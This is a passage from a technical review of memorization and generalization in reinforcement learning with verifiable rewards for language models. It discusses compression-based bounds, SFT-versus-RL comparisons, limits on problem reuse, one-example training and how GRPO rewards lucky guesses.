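As Tan and colleagues acknowledge, longer training could change this, since each hit makes the next one more likely. If every hit kept adding about 0.04 bits, a rough extrapolation suggests that the model would need about 20,000 rollouts to reliably produce a code it initially gives 1 time in 550. At eight rollouts per epoch, that would take more than 2,000 epochs, compared with about 13 in the *Tulu 3* test runs.

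RLVR therefore stores answers that the model already samples often. In the addition task, the model usually wrote the right sum, so training rewarded the same answer many times, and each rewarded rollout contained the whole answer. But if the model already gives an answer every time, training has nothing left to store. The model is most likely to store answers to problems that it sometimes gets right through luck or partial skill, perhaps in one rollout out of two or eight, and that it sees repeatedly during training.

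### Updates too small to hold a table

The size of the change to a model's weights also limits what it can have stored. A trained model is the base model plus an update, so if the update fits in a file of C bits, training can't have added a table that needs more than C bits.

Morris and colleagues made the update as small as they could. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes the weights only along directions set before training from the base model's weights and random numbers. Training adjusts a few multipliers that many parts of the network share. With 13 multipliers of 16 bits each, the whole update takes 208 bits. They ran GRPO for three epochs on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 grade-school word problems, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76% to 91% on problems outside the training set. SFT with an update of the same size reached 83%.

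A 208-bit update can store about 20 three-digit answers. Even at one bit per problem, it could store hints for fewer than 3% of the training set, so the gain can't come from a new lookup table. The held-out test supports the same conclusion, but the size argument doesn't depend on it.

Much of the gain may come from formatting. In a second experiment, with a different prompt and harder training problems, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 multipliers. More of the improvement remained on harder tests such as MATH-500, where the score rose from 64.6% to 74.6%, compared with 78.2% after training all 7.6 billion weights.

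The compression argument covers only what training added, so it can rule out that training stored the answers but not that the base model already held them. If it did, a few bits may be enough to make the model give them. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already there and that training changed only the style, for example by making answers longer. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same performance, and they mention earlier exposure to similar problems as a possible reason. A small update could also contain the habit of listing cases, which takes few bits because the habit is the same for every problem.

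Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned the size of an update into a guarantee about unseen problems. Only so many different updates fit in C bits, at most 2 for the first bit, 4 for two bits, and so on up to 2ᶜ. Any one of them might look better on the training problems than it really is, by luck, but luck of a given size becomes exponentially rarer as the number of problems grows. With many problems and few possible updates, it is unlikely that even one of them is so lucky. With probability at least 1 − δ, every update satisfies

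new accuracy ≥ training accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

m is the number of training problems, n is the number of answers sampled per problem to measure training accuracy, and ln is the natural logarithm. "New accuracy" means the expected accuracy on fresh problems from the same source.

In the mathematics run, m was 456,285, n was 64 and C was 7,726 bits. The formula subtracts 8.6 points for a guarantee that holds with 95% probability. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a sample of only 4,096 problems, which adds 2.2 points to that deduction.

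Under the same formula, a lookup table with ten bits for each problem has C = 10m, so m cancels out and the penalty is about √(5 ln 2), or 1.86. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, the formula then guarantees nothing, however many problems there are. With one bit per problem, the penalty is still 59 percentage points. The mathematics update had 0.017 bits per problem.

To get such small updates, Zhu and colleagues first trained Qwen3.5-4B with RLVR and an ordinary adapter. They then used this model as a teacher, training a second copy of the base model to match the teacher's token probabilities on the copy's own answers. They trained only 3,984 numbers in this copy, then rounded them to five levels and compressed them. The resulting updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits and kept 84–97% of the teachers' accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed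 accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the base model's. The base model succeeded on only about 5% of database queries, which require a special answer format, so some of the gain there probably comes from learning the format.

The guarantee applies only to the compressed students. For the same model with an ordinary adapter, even the smallest, the formula gave no useful guarantee. The proof therefore can't rule out memorization in ordinary RLVR, but this isn't evidence that it occurs.

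A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes the base model does not depend on the training problems. If pretraining included some of them, as it may well have with public competition questions, the base model could do better on those than on new problems, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Anyone using such a bound has to check for contamination first.

### Does SFT memorize while RL generalizes?

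The results in bits fit a popular slogan, the title of Chu, Zhai and colleagues' 2025 paper *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on a card game and a navigation task, starting SFT and reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint. In the game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use left and right. The prompt stated the new rule each time. Other tests kept the rules and changed the pictures.

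| What changed in the test | Before, % | After RL, % | After SFT, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, cards given as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Directions, surroundings given as text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Directions, surroundings given as images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| City (trained in New York) | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

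(The scores for changed directions count single steps.)

Reinforcement learning did better in every row, though its gains under the new card values were small and depended on feedback from the verifier, which the model could use to revise its formula. These gains were 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking and 0.48 points with one.

The SFT model failed here by continuing to apply a rule from training after the prompt had changed that rule, which is not how a lookup table would fail.

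Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced this failure to training prompts that never varied. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT on the moves up, down, left and right, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of puzzles. When the prompt renamed the moves A, B, C and D, the model solved none. In another test, the prompt renamed the moves as numbers but the program still accepted only the original words, and the model succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore the list of moves in the prompt because that list was the same in every training example.

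Lin and colleagues then gave the moves new random names in each training example. They also trained on worked reasoning instead of answers alone. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The hardest puzzles had a larger grid and two boxes instead of one.

| Training | Familiar puzzles, % | Moves renamed as letters, % | Hardest puzzles, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT on answers, varied names | 91 | 92 | 9 |
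| SFT on reasoning | 100 | 73 | 28 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied names | 100 | 97 | 40 |
| RL after a short SFT phase | 90 | 76 | 10 |

Varied names fixed the renaming problem, and worked reasoning helped with harder puzzles. But the worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model trained with reinforcement learning on the task, so the best SFT run partly copied the results of reinforcement learning. The study covers two tasks and two models, and Lin and colleagues chose each run's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests. Reinforcement learning still did better in one of the hardest cases, the card game with five cards, where a Llama model scored 37% with it and 23% with the best SFT method.

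How well SFT generalizes also depends on the amount of data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noted that SFT usually gets one correct solution per problem, while reinforcement learning gets eight rollouts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and tested it on twelve tasks outside mathematics, where reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct rollout per problem did worse. SFT on about 39,000 correct rollouts, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, came close. When they added wrong rollouts to match reinforcement learning's full total of about 138,000, SFT did as well as reinforcement learning or slightly better. A mixture with 10% of the rollouts from a stronger model did better still.

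A model that only memorized answers could hardly benefit from imitating wrong ones. Hou and colleagues suggest that the wrong rollouts still contain sound steps. They also found that larger training sets covered more of the rare solution methods, and that the models then used those methods more often on tests outside mathematics. But most of the rollouts in the best mixture came from a model trained with reinforcement learning, so SFT was again learning from the output of reinforcement learning.

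Formatting also makes the averages hard to interpret. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% after SFT on one solution per problem from the stronger model. Guessing would give about 10%, so the model must often have failed to give its answer in the expected format, a problem Lyu also found on multiple-choice tests.

Neither reply contradicts the measurements in bits, since a model can store details of its SFT examples and still learn a general method from varied data. The stored details matter for RLVR when it reuses the SFT problems, as in *DeepSeekMath*. If the model has already stored the answers during SFT, it will sample them often, and GRPO can reinforce them from the first epoch. Chu and colleagues saw a related effect with fixed rules. Reinforcement learning from a checkpoint with too much SFT could not restore performance under the new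 card values, and the model kept applying the rule from training.

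## Choosing how many problems to use and how often to repeat them

With RLVR, a model memorizes an answer most easily when it already gives that answer fairly often and trains on the problem repeatedly. Developers choose how often to repeat each problem before training starts. They can use the same amount of training on many problems seen once or on a few problems seen many times.

Researchers faced this choice before they applied reinforcement learning to language models. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained neural networks to control simulated machines from a limited set of starting positions, then tested them on 100 new ones. Harder tasks needed more variety in training. On Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing itself upwards, networks trained on very few starts did worse on new ones, and about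 ten starts closed the gap. An arm that throws a ball into a box needed about five. When the researchers put out five boxes and only one counted, a gap remained even after training on 100 starts.

They also tested for memorization by multiplying the reward in randomly chosen regions by random numbers, with a different pattern for each start. With one start, the network learned the random pattern, but with 100 it could not memorize all the patterns and learned the real task as long as some of the real reward remained. Those networks were small, though. A larger network memorized random labels for 10,000 images, and language models are far larger still, so variety alone may not stop them from memorizing.

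### Fewer problems, more repeats

If each appearance of a problem in training counts as one presentation, then

number of problems × reuse factor = total presentations

Tan and colleagues held out 500 mathematics problems in their scaling study. They fixed the total number of problem presentations in training and varied the reuse factor, which is the number of times each problem is seen. For example, 50,000 presentations could cover 2,000 problems seen 25 times each or 500 problems seen 100 times each. Every subset had the same mix of difficulty, and every pass ran from easy problems to hard ones. Performance on the held-out problems did not drop significantly up to a reuse factor of 25, but there were clear signs of overfitting at 100. The tests covered Qwen2.5 base models and versions trained to follow instructions.

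The harm therefore starts somewhere between 25 and 100 repeats. But with a fixed total, more repeats always mean fewer problems, so the experiment can't show whether the repetition or the lack of variety caused the harm. If variety is what matters, as the results from the simulated machines suggest, 25 repeats might be too many for a set of 50 problems. Tan and colleagues also ran some of their other experiments on Llama models, but not this one.

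### Training on one problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* went much further, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. In the problem, the pressure P of wind on a sail is proportional to the sail's area A times the cube of the wind's speed V, so P = kAV³. The pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds at 8 miles per hour, and the model must find the speed that gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet. The known pressure gives k = 4 / (2 × 8³) = 1/256, so V³ = 2,048 and V is about 12.7. The training set's answer is slightly off, at 12.8.

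The base model could nearly always do every step except the last. In 128 samples, it answered 12.7 or 12.70 57.8% of the time and 12.8, the answer on file, 6.3% of the time. That is about 1 in 16, so before training the model lacked about 4 bits of information about the answer on file.

The researchers found the wind problem by training on 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's success rate on each one varied during the run. The wind problem ranked first. They then filled each batch with 128 copies of it and sampled eight rollouts per copy, or 1,024 rollouts per step.

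| Training problems | MATH-500, % | Average of six mathematics tests, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| The wind problem | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| A geometry problem | 73.6 | 35.7 |
| Both | 74.8 | 36.6 |
| All 1,209 | 73.6 | 35.9 |

The paper's best-known result, the rise from 36.0% to 73.6%, comes from training on the geometry problem. Training on most of the other problems also raised the MATH-500 score by at least 28 points. The model almost never earned a reward on the two exceptions, because one had a wrong reference answer and the other was too hard, but training on them still raised the score by 18 and 9 points, respectively.

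The topic of the training problem mattered little. The model scored 66.1% on the number theory part of MATH-500 after training on one number theory problem and 82.3% after training on a precalculus problem, so it wasn't mainly learning about the topic.

Before step 100, the model was already passing its one training problem almost every time, yet its test scores kept rising. The six-test average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540 when the model trained on the wind problem, and by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000 when it trained on the geometry problem.

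This is puzzling because a problem that the model always passes adds nothing to the update. But the training included a bonus for varied output, which kept the model making occasional mistakes, and GRPO penalizes rare failures heavily. Without the bonus, test scores improved little after step 150. The researchers suggest that the bonus makes the model try new ways of writing, while the reward penalizes those that lead it to get a known answer wrong, but they have not tested this.

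After about 1,400 steps, the model had overfitted so badly to the wind problem, its one training problem, that its answers to it turned into long multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in. By then it had seen the problem about 179,000 times and written 1.4 million rollouts. Its answers to test problems remained readable, and at step 1,860 it scored 74.0% on MATH-500.

Late improvement on unseen problems resembles grokking, which often depends on weight decay, a steady shrinking of the network's weights during training. The researchers therefore tested what drives the gains by training on the wind problem with different parts of the method switched on.

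| What the training included | Best MATH-500 score, % |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 71.8 |
| Reward and weight decay | 71.4 |
| Reward, weight decay and a penalty for drifting from the base model | 70.8 |
| All of these and the bonus for variety | 74.8 |
| Weight decay and the drift penalty, without the reward | 39.0 |
| The bonus for variety alone | 63.4 |

Weight decay made no real difference, which counts against grokking as the explanation. The smaller differences in the table mean little, because the researchers used the test itself to pick each run's best score.

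### How much of the gain was formatting

The bonus for variety gave the model no information about correct answers but still produced a large gain, which suggests that the base model's output had an easily fixed fault. About 40% of its answers on MATH-500 became repetitive, and only 60% contained an answer box. After 60 steps of training on the wind problem, 97.4% contained a box and the score had reached 69.8%. The model had made nearly nine tenths of its eventual gain by then.

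The trained model was reaching correct answers that the base model had often failed to reach at all, not just moving its answers into the box. A second language model, which accepted a correct answer anywhere in the text, gave scores similar to those based on the boxed answers throughout training.

To measure how much of the gain came from formatting, the researchers also trained on the wind problem with a format reward. This raised the MATH-500 score by 29.4 points to 65.4%, about 80% of the 36.8-point gain from the correct reward. Across all six tests, the share was about two thirds.

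Training on only the last step, the cube root of 2,048, gave 65.4%, the same as the format reward, so the rest of the gain did not come from learning to take cube roots. The full problem also requires setting up an equation and using it twice, so the extra 7.4 points may come from practice with multi-step solutions.

Changing the reference answer shows that a model can memorize an answer and still improve in general. With 12.7 as the reference answer, the model scored 73.4%, about the same as with 12.8. With 4, it learned to give that wrong answer but still rose from 36.0% to 57.0% on MATH-500. In effect, it stored a false entry in a lookup table while its formatting improved. It scored 64.4% when the reference answer was a large number it never guessed, so learning the wrong answer was worse than receiving no reward.

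Formatting can dominate early results in ordinary runs too. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), scores on a programming test after one epoch ranged from 7.3% to 73.2%, depending mostly on how quickly each run learned the response format. By the fifth epoch, most runs had similar scores in programming and mathematics. A comparison between few and many problems can therefore mislead if it stops after the first epoch.

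### The same 32 problems at every step

In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) tested a method that reuses medium-difficulty problems during training. They expected overfitting if a problem could return after only two steps, but waits of 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps gave similar results on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. So they trained the model on the same 32 problems at every step, and it did as well as one trained on a set of 13,000, or better.

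They did not conclude that 32 problems are enough. Since Qwen2.5-Math can improve even with random rewards, they considered their tests on it invalid and warned against judging training methods by it alone. They used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B for their main experiments, but did not report a 32-problem run on either.

In those experiments, the method could bring back a problem up to 15 times. Scores rose faster at first than with ordinary training, but levelled off early. In two of the three comparisons, ordinary training levelled off about 2 points higher when it ran for longer. Baroian and Berger suspect that too much reuse caused the early levelling off, but their method also favoured problems of medium difficulty, and they ran each setting only once. Their results suggest caution about reusing problems with other models, but they don't establish 15 as a limit.

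### Why one problem can be enough and 500 too few

The two studies measured success differently, which partly explains why one problem seen 179,000 times did no visible harm while a reuse factor of 100 led to overfitting. Tan and colleagues compared small sets with larger ones, so a model could improve a great deal and still count as overfitted if training on a larger set would have improved it more. The one-problem study started from a model with badly formatted output and reported the checkpoint that scored best on the tests, so a single problem could produce most of the available gain.

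In the same study, one problem was often not enough for other models. Training on the wind problem alone raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B from 3.2% to 43.6% on MATH-500, but it reached 53.0% with 16 problems and 57.2% with 1,209. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning, gained 6.9 points on the six-test average with one problem and 10.5 with 16. Its scores began to fall after about 100 steps with one problem but kept improving for longer with more.

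The way GRPO works suggests another reason. A model trained on a single problem soon solves it almost every time, and further repeats then have little effect. A set of 500 problems will usually include many that the model solves only some of the time, and each of these can keep pushing the model towards that problem's answer. No one has tested this explanation directly, but the run on all 1,209 problems fits it. The model stopped improving noticeably on the tests after step 1,000, when it had seen each problem about 106 times, but its success on the training problems still had not levelled off at step 2,000.

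### When the model lacks the skill

A single example such as the wind problem can teach a model that already nearly solves it to finish its answers, and perhaps to use a method it already knows more reliably. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this also works when the model starts out weak at the task. They trained two models for 300 steps on one mathematics problem or one logic puzzle. SynLogic is a set of computer-generated puzzles of 35 types.

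| Model and test | Before, % | One problem, % | Full training set, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 65.2 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 0.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 30.3 | 38.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 21.0 |

Training on one problem helped only Qwen on mathematics, where the model was already strong. Training on the full set helped in all four cases, so the models could learn these tasks with enough varied problems.

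Qwen initially failed every rollout of the chosen SynLogic puzzle, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce, and the SynLogic rows alone are not a fair test. Wu and colleagues tried two other puzzles, which Qwen initially solved in 5 of 16 and 1 of 16 attempts. Within a few dozen training steps, it solved them most of the time. It also improved on other puzzles of the same type, which a lookup table could not explain, but not on puzzles of different types. Llama behaved similarly.

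Contamination doesn't explain all the gains from training on one problem either. After training on the logic puzzle it had initially failed, Qwen rose from 27.2% to 69.2% on a set of questions about operations. When given only part of each question, it couldn't complete any of them, so it had probably not memorized them. But training on the full set with random rewards also raised this score, to 53.6%, so much of the gain may not have come from learning the puzzle.

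Whether a model learns a skill it lacks depends on how often it succeeds with that skill during training. In the artificial tasks of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model's chance of learning a new action depended on how many groups of rollouts were likely to include a success with it. When that number was near the threshold for learning, luck decided whether the model learned the action, so a single run could mislead. Repeating a problem helps the model learn a missing skill only by giving it more chances to succeed.

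### Which repetition limits have support

The best-supported limit is a reuse factor of 25, for Qwen2.5 models trained on mathematics. The one-problem and 32-problem results do not justify a higher general limit, because they depend heavily on Qwen2.5-Math and its formatting. No comparable experiment sets a limit for Llama, newer models or subjects outside mathematics.

SFT can benefit from much more repetition. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) found that Olmo3-7B averaged 39% on reasoning tests after 32 epochs on 1,600 worked solutions, against 17% after one epoch on 51,200. Part of the reason was again that repetition taught the model to finish its answers. The gains levelled off around 32 to 64 epochs, when the model could predict nearly every token of its training text.

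In some RLVR runs, performance on held-out problems stops improving or gets worse well below a reuse factor of 25. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a model for about 13 epochs to write programs in Dafny, a language that lets a computer check proofs of a program's correctness. Late in the run, the reward on training problems kept rising while results on held-out problems got worse. Judging by the number of verifier calls, the training set had roughly 1,900 problems, close to the 2,000 in the earlier example of a reuse factor of 25. The 20-epoch run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving on validation problems after about five epochs.

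Scores can decline during a long run for reasons other than repetition. In the one-problem experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's scores began to fall before step 200 in almost every setup, whether the training set had one problem or 1,209, so general instability is a more likely cause than repetition.

Wrong reference answers can also make performance decline earlier in training. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained on correct answers kept improving for about three epochs, while one trained entirely on wrong answers peaked after about one and then got worse. The earlier decline could be a sign that the model was memorizing answers, since no sound method leads to the wrong ones, but continued reward for bad reasoning could also cause it without any memorization.

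The safest course is to measure accuracy on held-out problems throughout the run and stop when it no longer rises. Recording results for each problem as well as the average also helps, because a flat average can hide large changes in which problems the model solves. *RLoop* (2025) found that as many as 35% of problems could go from solvable to unsolvable between distant checkpoints, while the model learned to solve others.

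A model can also learn from far fewer problems, and so less variety, than the size of its training set suggests when most of the problems are too easy or too hard to produce mixed rewards. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) found that only 12.2% of about 78,000 mathematics problems were in a useful range of difficulty for gpt-oss-120b. Training for about one epoch on 862 such problems gave better results than training on about 7,000 problems with the original mix of difficulty.

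## Setting the difficulty when correct answers are rare

In RLVR, a model usually learns nothing from problems that are far too hard for it. When it does earn a reward on one, it may only have guessed the answer, and GRPO reinforces a lucky guess as strongly as a real solution.

### Groups without a success

GRPO scores each rollout only against the others in its group, so a group with no correct answers adds nothing to the update, even if some attempts came close.

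If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of 16 contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶. The last column below gives the chance of at least one success in 25 passes if the model doesn't improve in the meantime. We use 25 because it is the best-supported limit on repetition.

| Success rate per rollout | Chance of a success in 16 rollouts | Chance of a success in 25 passes (400 rollouts) |
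|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 81% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | 33% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 4% |

At a success rate of 1 in 1,000, the model would see the problem 63 times on average before a group contained a success. This is common with hard training sets. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of a set of hard problems within 16 attempts.

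When successes are rare, GRPO gives each one a large weight. A lone success among 16 rollouts, for example, gets an advantage of 3.87. This helps if the rollout contains good reasoning, but it does harm if the correct answer was a guess.

### What rare rewards select

Suppose a model guesses the right answer to a hard problem once in 100 tries and solves the problem once in 1,000. In 100,000 rollouts, it will produce about 1,000 lucky guesses and 100 solutions, so about 91% of the rewarded rollouts will be guesses.

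The share depends heavily on the form of the answer. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the training problems of MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by how many answers of the same form are possible. The table uses the paper's guessing rates for small integers and fractions, and assumes that the model guesses blindly whenever it doesn't solve the problem.

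| Form of the answer | Chance that a blind guess is right | Guesses among rewarded rollouts, if the model solves 1 in 1,000 | The same, if it solves 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of four options | 25% | 99.6% | 69% |
| Integer from −10 to 10 | 4.76% | 98% | 30% |
| Simple fraction | 1% | 91% | 8% |
| Integer from −100 to 100 | 0.5% | 83% | 4% |
| Integer from 0 to 999 | 0.1% | 50% | 1% |

Easily guessed answers are common even in a set without multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues count 55.95% of the MATH training problems as having answers from a small range. The share falls from 69.2% among the easiest problems to 45.9% among the hardest. Guesses can also do better than random, because some answers are more common than others. For example, always answering 2 would be right on 2.69% of the problems.

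To limit the effect, Wang and colleagues gave every correct rollout the same weight, however few correct rollouts its group contained. A small Qwen2.5 model trained this way scored 71.9% on SAT mathematics questions, compared with 65.6% after ordinary GRPO, but it scored lower on MATH-500 (53.6% against 56.6%). This is weak evidence about guessing, because the change in weights affects sound solutions as well as guesses, and the SAT scores are consistent with a test of only 64 questions, which would make the difference four questions.

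Even if 91% of rewarded rollouts are guesses, the model need not learn to guess. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a proof in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α, unsound reasoning does so with a lower probability β, and a share s of the rollouts use sound reasoning, then the mean reward is sα + (1 − s)β. On average, a sound rollout beats this mean by (1 − s)(α − β), and an unsound one falls short of it by s(α − β). With the figures above (α = 1, β = 0.01, s = 0.001), a solution beats the mean by 0.99 and a guess falls short by 0.001, so training on average favours solving over guessing.

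However, β is an average over all guesses. On any one problem, the guess that happens to be right earns the reward every time, just as a solution does. The proof is therefore reassuring about training on many different problems, where no single guess keeps earning the reward, but much less so about training on a few repeated problems. Wen and colleagues also note that the assumption can fail. If a model's existing biases lead it to right answers through bad reasoning, GRPO may reinforce that reasoning.

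### Experiments on very hard problems

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sampled eight answers to each training problem from Qwen2.5-Math models and sorted the problems by how many of the answers were correct. Training only on problems with no correct answers gave the smallest gains, with an average of 30.9% over five mathematics tests, compared with 36.7% after training on the full set. Removing these problems from the full set improved the results.

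The researchers then trained on one problem at a time, using ten problems from each level of difficulty. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved the model's accuracy on other problems. Some hard problems helped too, but many made the model much worse, sometimes worse than before training. In one harmful case, the model answered a geometry problem with only the number 40 in an answer box. This was correct, but the problem involved parallel lines, an angle of 130° and a right angle, so 40 was one of a few likely answers. In other harmful cases, training rewarded responses that miscalculated or misread the question but still ended in the right number.

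These examples fit the lucky-guess account, but there are too few of them to show how much of the damage came from guesses. In Helff and colleagues' rule-finding tasks, too, models mostly resorted to listing cases on the medium and hard levels.

Unsound reasoning also persists on problems that a trained model answers correctly. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) reports a blind human review of four trained 1.5B models' solutions to 100 problems that all four had answered correctly. The reviewers judged the reasoning spurious in 32% of the GRPO model's solutions. Wen and colleagues looked at questions that a larger model had come to answer correctly almost every time during training. For the median question, only about 70% of the correct answers had sound reasoning. Once every rollout is correct, GRPO can no longer remove the flaws.

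### An invented puzzle language

Guessing rarely works when the answer is a program that must pass a set of tests. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) used such a task to test whether RLVR can teach a model something it previously failed to do even in many attempts.

Sun and colleagues adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. A factory can remove the colour at the front of the tape and route the robot based on that colour, or it can add a colour at the end. They invented a text language for describing factories and wrote new families of puzzles, so the model could not have seen the solutions. In the main experiment, each puzzle required a factory that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence, such as blue, red, red, red.

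There were 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of them at pass@128. With 100 puzzles and 128 failures on each, its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. The researchers then tried three kinds of training:

1. With a reward only for programs that passed every test, the model made no progress.
2. With partial credit for the share of tests passed, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 programs passed every test.
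3. Starting from a model warmed up with partial credit, they switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, under 1% of programs passed every test. Then the success rate shot up, and the model ended at nearly 100%, on the test puzzles as well.

Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts each, so the flat stretch took about 346,000 rollouts and showed the model each training puzzle about 29 times. Anyone watching the reward could easily have stopped the run too early. (Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, though in small networks the word refers to a late gain on unseen examples after the network has fitted the training ones, and here the training reward was flat too.)

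A lookup table of training puzzles could not have solved the test puzzles. The programs also suggest an algorithm. Before training, one of the model's factories for the sequence blue, red, red, red rejected the robot at the first colour that didn't fit. After training, its factory kept track of how much of the sequence it had matched and treated a blue that came too early as a new start, which is a standard way to search for a pattern in text. The model may well have known this method from ordinary programming, since its failed attempt also describes tracking progress through states. In that case, RLVR taught it to carry out a known algorithm correctly in a new language.

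The same jump appeared on a second family of puzzles and with a 14B model from another developer. But warm-up with partial credit failed on a harder family, in which the factory had to put colours at the front of the tape, and no program ever passed all its tests.

Sun and colleagues tested transfer on a different task, writing Python programs that predict where a bouncing object will be at a given time. They trained the same model on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds, such as those with a rotating container or several objects. The model could already solve some of these, so they used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. Success on the training problems jumped to about 70% at around step 200.

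| Test problems | Programs that passed every test |
|---|---|
| Basic, as in training | 70–85% |
| Easy (one level harder) | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | under 10% |
| Two trained features combined, such as gravity and a moving container | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the motion exactly periodic | near 0% |

The success on combined features is impressive because the model had practised them only separately. Sun and colleagues suggest that code makes this easier, since a program can join two pieces of simulation without a new idea. They attribute the failure on periodic motion to the need for a qualitatively different solution. But the laws of motion are the same there, so a fully correct simulator should handle these cases too. This failure and the steep decline on harder levels suggest that many of the learned programs were closer to heuristics that work on scenes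 like those in training. Some of the decline may also come from small numerical errors that add up over many collisions.

### Two tasks with easily guessed answers

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, found much less evidence of an algorithm on two textbook problems. In activity scheduling, the model must choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible. In the other, it must find the longest increasing subsequence, which is the longest selection of numbers that rises while keeping the original order. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, that is 335, 452, 606, so the length is 3.

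Alam and Rastogi trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 20 epochs and tested it on problems of different lengths from those in training. Each problem had 5 to 16 rows and only one best selection of rows. The reward could depend on either the size of the selection or the exact list of rows. A problem with 12 rows has at most 12 possible sizes but 4,095 possible selections, so the size is far easier to guess.

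When they rewarded only the size, the results differed between the two tasks. On scheduling, the most common of 256 answers gave the right size 68% of the time, up from about 24%, and the right rows 34% of the time, up from 0.4%. On increasing subsequences, the model stopped reasoning after a few updates and gave short responses. It got the length right more often but still rarely named the right rows. A bonus for writing out its reasoning kept the responses long, but nearly all of them contained Python code that the model did not work through to get its answer.

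Alam and Rastogi investigated how the model handled increasing subsequences by trying to predict its answers from simple features of the numbers, such as the longest unbroken rise. These features explained none of the variation in the base model's answers, but 74% after training. They conclude that the model had learned superficial heuristics. The prediction test is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the features closely approximate the correct length and would also predict the answers of a model that was always right. The features explained even more of the variation, 78%, for a model rewarded for the exact rows, although it found the right rows far more often. The stronger evidence is that the first model stopped writing out its working and could not identify the numbers in the subsequence.

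Rewarding the exact rows helped on both tasks. The model's most common answer then named the right rows about 72% of the time on scheduling and 40–42% on subsequences. But the model may not have used the textbook method for scheduling, which starts by sorting the activities by finishing time. Its answers often began with a list it called sorted, but only about 2% of these lists were in exactly the right order. A partly sorted list may sometimes be enough to find the best schedule, so the model could still have used a flawed version of the method.

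The studies used different models and different tasks, so the form of the answer can't be the only explanation for the contrast with the puzzle language. But in Alam and Rastogi's experiments, changing what the verifier checked was enough to make the model much better at finding actual solutions.

### Does RLVR add abilities?

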